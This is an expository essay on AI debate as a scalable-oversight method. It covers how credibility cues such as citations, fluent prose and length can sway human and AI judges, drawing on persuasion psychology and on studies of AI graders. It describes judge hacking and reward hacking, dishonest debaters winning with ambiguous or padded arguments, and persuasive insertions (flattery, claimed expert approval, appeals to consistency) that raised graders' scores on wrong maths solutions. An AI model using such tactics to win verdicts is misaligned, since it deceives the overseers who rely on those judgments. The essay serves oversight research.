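# Credibility Cues and the AI Debate Judge: How Citations, Fluency and Length Can Decide an Argument

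## What AI debate asks of a judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which of them is right. The method depends on what persuades the judge, whose verdict developers can then use as a reward in training.

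Suppose two models debate the average speed of a train that covers the first half of its route at 30 kilometres an hour and the second half at 60. One answers 45, in three fluent paragraphs that define the arithmetic mean, cite two physics textbooks and call the result standard. The other answers 40 and says only that the train spends twice as long on the slow half. The second model is right, since a 60-kilometre route would take an hour and a half. A judge who does the calculation will see this, but one who doesn't has to go by how the answers look, and the wrong one looks much better.

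The textbooks, the length and the assured tone are credibility cues. Such cues make a message seem trustworthy but don't affect the quality of its argument, which is how well its reasons support its conclusion. If judges decide by these cues, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to produce the cues.

### The debate game

Developers already train models on judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge does the rating. Both methods need a rater who can tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of people rating code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. UK AISI's research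 agenda *Cognitive Science* (2025) calls the general problem scalable oversight, the field's term for how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

Debate tries to solve this by having a second model look for faults in the first model's answer. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither model gains by leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged.

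Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either point and didn't need to. Ideally the exchange runs until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It covers only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can infer from one game of Go between masters which of them is probably better.

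This hope has a mathematical version. Let H be a check that the judge can carry out quickly on a question q. A model working alone must find an answer x for which H(q, x) is true. If a critic can respond, x must survive every possible reply y, so the condition becomes "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". A judge who checks one model's answers can settle problems in the class NP, and a judge of a debate with polynomially many steps and perfect play can settle everything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger. A mathematician proving this result can choose a judge to suit the problem, but developers have to work with the judges they can get.

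The 2018 experiment had a similar limit. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. That is a large gain, but players could not misrepresent a pixel, and pixels have no tone of voice. The pattern of errors is more worrying. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liar's wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The players, search programs with full access to the judge, had found its weak spots. Irving and colleagues attributed the clustering to a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels. Even so, it is a small, early example of how debaters can exploit a judge's systematic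 errors.

Many later experiments use a simpler form, the critique protocol, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic argues against it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarize it as "answer, critique, judge". The usual comparison is consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and has no opponent. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so always believing the consultant gives a judge 50% accuracy. In some versions the judge may question the consultant, but no participant has an incentive to point out that the textbooks the consultant cites are irrelevant.

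### What happens when the verdict is a reward

A judge's random errors add noise to training, which tends to average out over many examples, but systematic errors do not average out. If a judge reliably gives extra credit for citations, training will teach debaters to cite, whether or not anyone intended it. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, warns in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

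Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) take the term from work by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. It is a special case of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. We should expect judge hacking because convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem, as Google DeepMind notes in its post on its 2026 debate experiments. Using a judge as capable as the model it rates does not prevent it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts, with no answer key, fails for structural reasons.

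Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two models with a shared incentive could agree on the same lie. So they kept the debate competitive and relied on each debater to expose the other's falsehoods.

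Studies of debate do not all measure success the same way. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth, while proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. If a proposer is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the judge approves every answer, judge accuracy is 90% even though the judge has done nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, track the judge with a correlation measure that gives no credit for blanket approval. They count a fall in that measure during training as reward hacking, and they report proposer accuracy separately.

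The two can also move in opposite directions. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, a research update by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), reports this combination. A proposer can still learn from a judge that critics fool quite often, as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Everything above assumes that truth has some advantage in a debate. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying is harder than exposing an opponent's lie. The intuition is that a false statement has to fit with everything else the judge can check, so an opponent who keeps pressing will eventually find a point where it doesn't. They call this an empirical claim that has to be tested in each setting. Kovařík and Carey (2019) developed a mathematical framework for studying the same question in *(When)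 Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

The claim depends on two conditions, and either can fail. One is that a debater must find the refutation. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect stronger debaters to produce better verdicts only if their skill at refuting grows alongside their general skill at arguing. There is some reason to doubt that it will. UK AISI notes that in studies with human debaters at OpenAI, which Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate.

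The other condition is that the judge must recognise a refutation on seeing one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing, honest debater had correctly named the flaw in the other side's argument. A debater can therefore give a correct refutation and still lose, but the sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens because the researchers deliberately selected failures.

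### The argument that cues cancel

Defenders of debate can reasonably answer the worry about textbooks and assured tone by pointing out that both debaters can use such cues. In most training set-ups the debaters are copies of one model, so they write equally well and can cite equally many sources. If each side uses every cue available, the cues balance and only the quality of the arguments separates the two sides. Consultancy has no such balance, which counts in debate's favour.

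A simple formula makes it easier to see what this reply needs. It is an illustration only, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let p be the probability that the honest side wins, and write

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (gap in argument quality) + b × (gap in cues)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the honest side wins. Each gap is the honest side's score minus the dishonest side's. The weight a is large for a judge who responds to reasons, and b is large for one who responds to appearances.

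If the honest side has the better argument, the quality term is 1. When both sides present themselves equally well, the cue term is zero and the honest side wins 73% of the time. If the dishonest side presents itself better, so that the cue term is −1, the honest side's win rate drops to 50%. At −1.5 it drops to 38%. Crossing the 50% line matters more for training than the size of the drop suggests, because a model that can choose which answer to defend will drift towards the side that wins more often. At 38%, it therefore learns to defend the wrong answer, even though the judge still gives the better argument its full weight, because the cues weigh slightly more.

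The cancelling argument holds when the cue gap is near zero, but a gap can arise in several ordinary ways. The most obvious is that one side uses cues more, or uses them better. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on debaters of roughly matched strength. Debaters that share one set of weights meet that condition, but the model may still defend a true answer and a false one in different styles.

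The protocol may also favour a role. A judge who leans towards whoever is finding fault, or whoever spoke last, adds a fixed amount to one side's log-odds before the debate starts. Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this in early runs without a word limit, where the critic's texts grew longer and the critic came to win on almost every question. For advantages that come from speaking order, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, or playing each debate twice with the order reversed. They also suggest borrowing komi, the 6.5 points given to the second player in Go. In the formula, komi would cancel the fixed amount, but someone would first have to measure it, and it is unclear how to get a graded score from a judge who only picks winners.

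Word limits create a different problem, because in a short turn a citation takes up room that a reason could have used. Carro and colleagues asked their debaters to stay within 100 words a turn, and Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150. At these lengths, the side with a good argument has to cut some of its explanation to fit in credibility cues, while the side with a poor argument has little to explain and gives up less. The model that answered 45 could use all its words to cite textbooks. But a limit also caps how many cues either side can add, and experiments would have to show which effect is larger.

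Even equal cues may do harm. If reading two sets of citations leaves the judge with less attention for the reasons, the weight a shrinks. Halving a in the example above lowers the honest side's win rate from 73% to 62%, even with no cue gap. Dual-process theories of persuasion, which distinguish careful thought about a message from quick reliance on its surface, address whether people's attention works this way.

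### The calls for research on judges

The weights a and b are properties of judges, so studying the debaters won't reveal them. Irving and Askell (2019) argued this early, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They describe debate as an amplifier. It improves a judge who is biased but willing to correct the bias once someone points it out, and it worsens a judge who happily accepts flattering evidence. They suspected a threshold of ability between the two, admitted this was only intuition, and did not know which side of it people fall on.

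Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people as both debaters and the judge, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued about theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and therefore picked the liar. The honest debater never learned what the judge was thinking, so the misunderstanding went uncorrected. Irving and Askell also asked whether some people judge better than others, whether training helps, whether skill carries over from one subject to the next, and whether limiting debaters to calm, factual statements would make judging easier.

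UK AISI has since taken up the programme and put systematic human error first in its 2025 agenda. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, invited researchers to apply for funding to study it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, notes that Anthropic's research agenda singles out the same weakness in debate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, extend the criticism to AI training generally, arguing that it relies on human judgment at every stage and that hardly anyone has examined how people make those judgments.

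In one item on its list, UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals. Between people, such cues can be informative as well as misleading, partly because bluffing well is difficult, but a debater rewarded in training for winning has a strong incentive to learn to bluff well.

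## What persuasion experiments found about arguments and credibility cues

By the late 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion, but the results conflicted. Expert speakers persuaded people in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally did worse than speakers with no expertise. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) complain in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that nearly every variable had a similarly mixed record. Two theories from the period explain this in much the same way, by proposing that a cue's influence depends on how much thought the listener gives to the arguments.

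### Two models of persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model explains persuasion in terms of elaboration, the amount of careful thought a person gives to information relevant to the issue. Elaboration can range from no thought at all to working through every argument and fitting it into what one already knows. When elaboration is high, people follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and whether they are persuaded depends on the merits of the arguments. When it is low, they follow the peripheral route and respond to something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of reasons given.

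High elaboration requires both motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo imagine people hearing the Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform. One goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates the household's taxes under the new rules, while another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. The only difference between them may be that the first cares more. But a listener who cares a great deal may still lack the knowledge or time to evaluate the proposal, or may find it incomprehensible, and Petty and Cacioppo say such a person may be forced to rely on cues. This case matters most for AI debate because telling a judge to be diligent does not give it knowledge it lacks.

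A person can think hard without elaborating. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One tests each option against what they know of the subject. The other doesn't know the subject, and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that the last two answers were "c" so this one is probably "b". The second student may have read every question, may be able to repeat it, and may be concentrating hard, but is thinking only about exam technique and not about the subject.

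Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people try to understand and evaluate the arguments, while in heuristic processing they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, treats the choice between them as a trade-off. Rules save effort, but people who rely on them too much will wrongly accept some conclusions and wrongly reject others. People can therefore be expected to think systematically when being right matters to them and to use rules when it doesn't.

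The models differ in emphasis. Chaiken's specifies the rules people use, and later versions emphasize that both kinds of processing can happen at once. Petty and Cacioppo emphasize that the same feature of a message can be an argument or a cue, or can change how much people think and in which direction. Their example is a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The scenery is relevant information for a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, but only pleasant for an older non-smoker. Whether a debater's citation is a cue therefore depends on what it contributes. In the earlier train example, a textbook that explains how to average speeds over equal distances is evidence, while one that defines the arithmetic mean only looks like evidence.

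### Why the interaction is the test

Both models predict that when people think harder, a source's expertise should sway them less and good arguments should sway them more. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. An experiment that finds only that experts are more persuasive than non-experts does little to support either model, because people could be giving expertise the same weight however hard they think.

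The best-known test is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Each student heard a man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

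- Half the students learned that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might come in ten years.
- Half believed that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The others believed that a class at a local high school had written the report.
- Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

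The two versions were equally long, and the same man read both. The table shows how favourable each group was to the exam afterwards, in standardised scores. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
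| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Averaged across these groups, strong arguments added about 1.1 points among students who might have to take the exam and 0.3 among those who would not. An expert source added 0.1 points among the affected students and 0.7 among the others. In the illustrative formula for debate, a high personal stake corresponds to a large weight on argument quality and a small weight on cues, and a low stake corresponds to the reverse.

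Among the unaffected students, weak arguments from the Commission did better than strong arguments from the high-school class (0.25 against −0.12). The difference is not statistically significant, but such a pattern would defeat the purpose of a debate, because the side with better credentials would beat the side with better arguments.

The experiment is less solid than its fame suggests. Each group had only about 18 students, and the interaction between involvement and expertise barely reached significance (F(1, 137) = 3.92, p < .05). The interaction between involvement and argument quality was stronger (F = 6.05, p < .02). However, the materials may have confounded quality with the use of numbers. The strong version contained more statistics and the weak version more quotations and opinions, so listeners who simply trusted numbers would have seemed to respond to quality. But the less involved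 students responded less to the difference between the versions. If trust in numbers were the whole explanation, they should have responded at least as much as the others, because they had less reason to think.

Students with a personal stake recalled no more of the arguments than students without one, and how much students recalled was almost unrelated to how far they agreed (the correlations were 0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one). Petty and colleagues conclude that argument quality works through evaluation, with memory playing little part. The point isn't settled, because Chaiken found a modest correlation of 0.26 between recall and opinion change among her more involved readers. Still, a judge who can restate an argument accurately hasn't necessarily assessed it.

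The expert label raised students' ratings of how qualified the speaker was from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, but strong arguments raised the same ratings more, from 4.9 to 7.6. People infer expertise from good arguments as well as the other way round. So a judge who says that one debater seemed more credible was not necessarily swayed by credibility cues.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, found the same pattern with advertisements for disposable razors. Celebrity endorsers had more influence on readers with little stake in the product, while argument quality had more influence on readers who were about to choose a razor.

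### Are more arguments better arguments?

Length is hard to study as a cue because a longer message often contains more reasons, as in Chaiken's first experiment. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal such as switching to a three-term year. All the students expected to return later to discuss a topic, but only some expected that topic to be the proposal they had read about.

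Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Among the other students, likability made a significant difference (an average shift of 2.59 points on a 15-point scale when the administrator was likable, against 1.18 when he was not) and the number of arguments did not. These results fit the predicted reversal but don't establish it, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ. Chaiken reports that when she tested the difference directly, neither interaction came close to significance (p = .24 and .25).

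Her second experiment gives better support. Eighty students in Toronto read either one argument from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one. Students who believed the proposed change was years away moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker with one argument and 2.18 for the unlikable speaker with five. Those who expected it soon moved slightly more for the unlikable speaker, by 3.73 points compared with 2.78. This time the interaction was significant, although the difference among students who expected the change soon was not significant on its own.

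Petty and colleagues objected that a reader can notice that a message contains six arguments without thinking about any of them. Chaiken's involved readers might therefore have replaced one cue with another, the number of arguments. For this reason, Petty and colleagues kept the number at eight in their own experiment.

Petty and Cacioppo then tested the number of arguments separately from their quality in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read three or nine arguments for the comprehensive exam, either all strong or all weak. *Top 10 reasons*, a later paper on the number of arguments, gives as an example of a strong argument that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. A weak one was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates resembled racial discrimination.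 Among students with little at stake, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when all nine were weak. Among students who expected to take the exam, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones were less persuasive than three.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to prefer longer arguments. If strong cases in everyday life tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones, people may come to treat length as a sign of strength. This rule fails when writers pad their messages. In the study, length had little effect on readers who already knew a lot about the topic.

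However, using more arguments does not reliably make a message more persuasive. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes an experiment that also compared nine arguments with three, and gave students a real stake by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It found no significant main effect on any measure. The arguments were of middling quality, which may be why adding more of them made the involved students neither more nor less persuaded. When researchers added weak arguments to strong ones in another message about comprehensive exams, the message changed attitudes less.

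### When the listener can't follow the argument

The experiments described so far changed how much people wanted to think. A weak judge in an AI debate is limited by ability instead, so experiments that varied people's ability to think are more relevant.

Distracting people reduces their ability to think about a message. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive. The distraction interrupted the thoughts the message would have provoked, which were objections when the arguments were weak and agreement when they were strong. In a later experiment, distracted people relied more on their mood, and extra time to think restored the influence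 of argument strength.

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested whether an expert's credentials matter more when the testimony is harder to understand. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied whether an expert's testimony was simple or highly technical and whether the expert's credentials were outstanding or moderate. When the testimony was technical, jurors found the expert with outstanding credentials more persuasive. When it was simple, they relied mainly on the content, and credentials had little effect.

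This is the classic experiment most like an AI debate. The jurors had to give a verdict on a factual question after hearing opposing evidence, and nothing suggests that they were indifferent. They relied on credentials when they had trouble using the testimony. But a witness's credentials are hard to fake, unlike a debater's confident tone.

Cues can also be much subtler than credentials. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Psychologists use the term "fluency" for how easily people process information, and people seem to mistake it for a sign of truth.

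The experiment contained no arguments, and most people don't know where Osorno is, so it shows what happens when a judge has almost nothing besides the cue to go on. It also varied the colour of the print, not the quality of the prose. Polished writing may well have a similar effect, because it also makes a statement easier to take in, but the experiment didn't test this. The result does show that a cue can affect a reader's judgement without the speaker claiming any authority, and probably without the reader noticing.

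### When careful readers use cues anyway

Credibility cues can sway even a capable and attentive judge, as Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran showed in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994). Students read a description of a new telephone answering machine. Some believed the description came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, and others that it came from sales staff at Kmart, a discount chain. Some believed their opinions would affect whether the machine went on sale, and others that their opinions hardly mattered. The description was clearly favourable, clearly unfavourable or ambiguous, with both good and bad points.

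Students mostly followed the source when they thought their opinions hardly mattered, and followed the content when they thought their opinions mattered and the content was clear. Both results fit the earlier experiments. But when the product description was ambiguous, the source also swayed the students who were trying hard. It did so partly by changing their thoughts about the product. The same mixed evidence looked better to them when it came from the trusted magazine.

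Petty and Cacioppo allow for this too, distinguishing relatively objective elaboration, which makes good arguments look better and bad ones worse, from biased elaboration, which favours one side whatever its arguments. Additional biased elaboration can leave a judge more confident but no more accurate. It also makes the cue's influence harder to detect, because the judge can give reasons that refer only to the evidence.

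### Objections and replications

Critics have long objected that the elaboration likelihood model is nearly true by definition. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by asking people to think about a message and seeing whether their thoughts were mostly favourable, so it is unsurprising that these arguments persuade people who think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses Daniel O'Keefe's 1990 point that if argument strength had no effect on people who were thinking hard, researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments rather than that the model was wrong.

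I think the objection is right about that half of the model, though it leaves the other half standing.

The pretest establishes how the arguments affect people who think about them. The results could still have been different on how the arguments affect people who don't, and on whether an expert label loses its influence once people start thinking.

The definition causes a more practical problem for AI debate. A strong argument in these experiments is one that thoughtful people like, and thoughtful people can like a false one. Petty and Cacioppo say that even an objective search for the truth may not reach it. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that "quality" in these studies also combines how well an argument supports its claim with how desirable the claimed consequence is. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two separately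 in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that desirability had its own effect. Desirable consequences may reasonably matter to someone deciding whether to support an exam, but they should not matter to a judge deciding how fast a train went. Debate researchers can avoid much of this trouble by using questions with known answers.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) raise a more radical objection, that there is only one process. They credit the two models with explaining why the same variable has different effects in different circumstances, but hold that arguments and cues are both just evidence. "An expert says so" supports a conclusion in the same way as "test scores rose", provided the listener believes the rule that connects the evidence to the conclusion. They argue that the type of evidence was confounded with its difficulty in the classic experiments,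 because information about the source was usually a brief line at the start, while the arguments were long and came later. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the source information long and complicated, it influenced involved people more than uninvolved ones.

Defenders of the two-route view can reply that Petty and Cacioppo already allow a source to serve as an argument. Both accounts predict that a debate judge who cannot process the difficult evidence will rely on the easy evidence, which limits how much the dispute matters here, but they suggest different remedies. If difficulty is what counts, an honest debater may do better to give a short, plain refutation than to hope for a more attentive judge, and a dishonest debater could fool a careful judge with elaborate credentials that take work to read.

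Replications have had mixed results. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) is a meta-analysis of the earlier studies. When an issue affected people's practical interests, strong arguments persuaded involved people more than uninvolved ones, but the finding that weak arguments persuaded them less was not as consistent. When an issue touched people's values, involvement tended to make them resist persuasion altogether. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable", though in its own two experiments argument strength mattered more when involvement was high.

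The most prominent failed replication concerns need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much a person enjoys thinking. In a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, people high in this trait responded more to the difference between strong and weak arguments than people low in it. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 3* (2016), with about 2,700 participants from 20 university pools and about 700 more online, and did not find that the trait changed how much argument strength mattered.

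In *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* (2017), Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu argued that Many Labs 3 had departed from the original procedure in ways that mattered. They ran both procedures side by side, and the interaction appeared only under the one closer to the original. This reply is stronger than criticism alone, but it comes partly from one of the original authors, and it implies that fairly modest changes of procedure can make the effect disappear. Many Labs 3 did not test personal relevance, source expertise or complex testimony, so it neither supports nor weakens those results. It does give a reason to trust the direction of the classic findings more than their size.

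### Five predictions for debate judges

These experiments differ greatly from AI debate. Most participants heard a single message with no opposing reply, so their position was closer to consultancy than to debate. They were mostly students, and the experimenters usually measured agreement, with no correct answer to compare it with. An AI judge has no personal stake like the students' exam, so observable checking of claims has to stand in for elaboration. The five predictions below are therefore inferences that the psychologists did not test on AI judges, and some have better support than others.

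1. **Judges who are less able to follow the arguments will lean more on cues.** This has the most direct support, from the mock jurors and from the readers whose knowledge protected them against length. If it is right, adding an irrelevant citation should change more verdicts when the judge is weaker, or when the same judge faces a harder question. There is a limit, since a judge has to recognise a cue in order to use it, and a very weak model might miss the significance of a prestigious journal. A cue effect of the same size at every level of ability would count against the prediction.

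2. **Making an able judge examine each claim will raise the weight of argument quality.** The experiments on personal relevance suggest this, because they changed how much people thought without changing what they knew. The word "able" is essential. A judge who cannot assess the claims may respond to the instruction like the unprepared exam student, with more effort and no more elaboration. Restating each claim shouldn't be enough either, so experiments need to distinguish AI judges that check claims from those that repeat them.

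3. **Removing one cue will leave the others.** If a judge relies on cues for want of a better way to decide, deleting the citations does nothing to supply one, and the judge can still go by length or confident tone, which training would then reward. The prediction follows from the logic of both models, but none of the experiments above removed one cue and measured whether people turned to another, so it is more speculative than the first two.

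4. **Source verification will help only if it covers the claims that decide the question.** Suppose a checker confirms that both physics textbooks define the arithmetic mean exactly as the debater said. The quotations are accurate and the answer of 45 is still wrong, because the deciding claim is that this kind of average applies to a train covering equal distances. A judge who sees the word "verified" may nevertheless trust the whole argument more, and then the label has become a cue. This extends Petty and Cacioppo's point that one feature can serve as an argument or a cue, and experiments with verified quotations and limited fact-checks can test it.

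5. **When the arguments are ambiguous, cues will sway even careful judges.** This comes from the answering-machine experiment and sets a limit on the second prediction. Checking each claim should protect a judge when the checks give clear results. When they don't, the judge has to interpret mixed evidence, and a debater's apparent authority can influence the interpretation. To test this, researchers would have to vary the clarity of the evidence separately from the ability of the judge, because a difficult question and an ambiguous one can produce the same wrong verdict for different reasons.

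## AI graders shown citations, rhetoric and longer answers

AI judges are easier to experiment on than mock jurors, because the same judge can read an answer twice with no memory of the first reading. Researchers have used this to measure the effect of each credibility cue separately. Most of their experiments involve no debate. The judge scores a single answer or picks the better of two, as in RLAIF, so the results show how far cues sway a judge without a critic's help.

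### Adding a cue and changing nothing else

The basic method is a paired design, in which researchers show the same judge an answer and a copy of it with a cue added. In one example from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), the question is where a man was when he lay on soft moss and looked up at the trees. Every version of the answer is "a forest", but the versions differ in features such as length, tone, citations and claimed source. The facts never change, so the researchers treat any change in score as bias. An opinion picked up in training can't explain the change either, because the same judge scores both versions.

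When the judge picks between two answers, the usual measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after researchers add the cue. But some judges change their verdict when they see exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

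where the consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat. Suppose a judge repeats 91 verdicts out of 100 when nothing has changed, but keeps only 85 when one answer gains a citation. Fifteen verdicts changed, but about nine would have changed anyway, so the citation accounts for roughly six. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 in 100.

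This correction can change which judge looks better. The study compared ordinary AI judges, which write a short explanation and a verdict, with typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. The median decision model beat the median ordinary judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the raw robustness rate, but in only three by the excess. The decision models had looked robust largely because they almost never change a verdict by chance.

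It also matters which answer gets the cue. Many bias tests come from CALM, a benchmark that Jiayi Ye and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). CALM pads the worse answer, and its example of an invented citation is in the worse answer too. This placement exposes a bias towards citations, but it makes a bias against them look like good judgement, because the judge picks the better answer more often. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also ran these tests with the cue on the better answer, and the results changed a great deal.

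### Persuasive language in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhetoric sways AI judges grading mathematics, where it should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and had people check the results. Fourteen AI judges then scored each solution for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language of seven kinds. Some claimed that an expert or most people agreed with the solution, or that it matched the judge's earlier verdicts or its role as a logical evaluator. Others flattered the judge, asked for pity or mentioned the effort put into the work.

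Hwang and colleagues report that persuasion raised scores by up to 8% on average. The 8% is the largest rise in any judge's average score on a single benchmark. It occurred when the text appealed to consistency, which raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on a set of competition questions from 3.88 to 4.19. Most other changes were much smaller. Claims of expert approval raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave by 3.3% to 6.2% and changed those from a large Qwen model by between −1.3% and +2.7%.

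Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that every judge is vulnerable needs some qualification. Across seven kinds of persuasion and six benchmarks, GPT-4o's average score rose in only 14 of 42 cases. When the text claimed that most people agreed, GPT-4o lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%. Their averages for each kind of persuasion, such as 3.55% for appeals to consistency, leave out the cases where scores fell.

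The scores before any persuasion are arguably more worrying, because GPT-3.5 gave these wrong solutions about 4 points out of 5. Some may have deserved partial credit for a sensible method, but a judge that misses the error has little to go on besides presentation. Small effects can also add up. Two kinds of persuasion together raised a mid-sized Qwen judge's scores by up to 10.6%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, a claim of expert approval raised one side's win rate from 36% to 41%, though with so few questions the change could be partly noise.

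The first prediction drawn from the persuasion experiments was that weaker judges would rely more on cues. The evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, were among the easiest to sway, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was persuaded more often than the 8-billion one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may understand persuasive language better and so respond to it more. This fits the caveat that a judge has to recognise a cue to use it.

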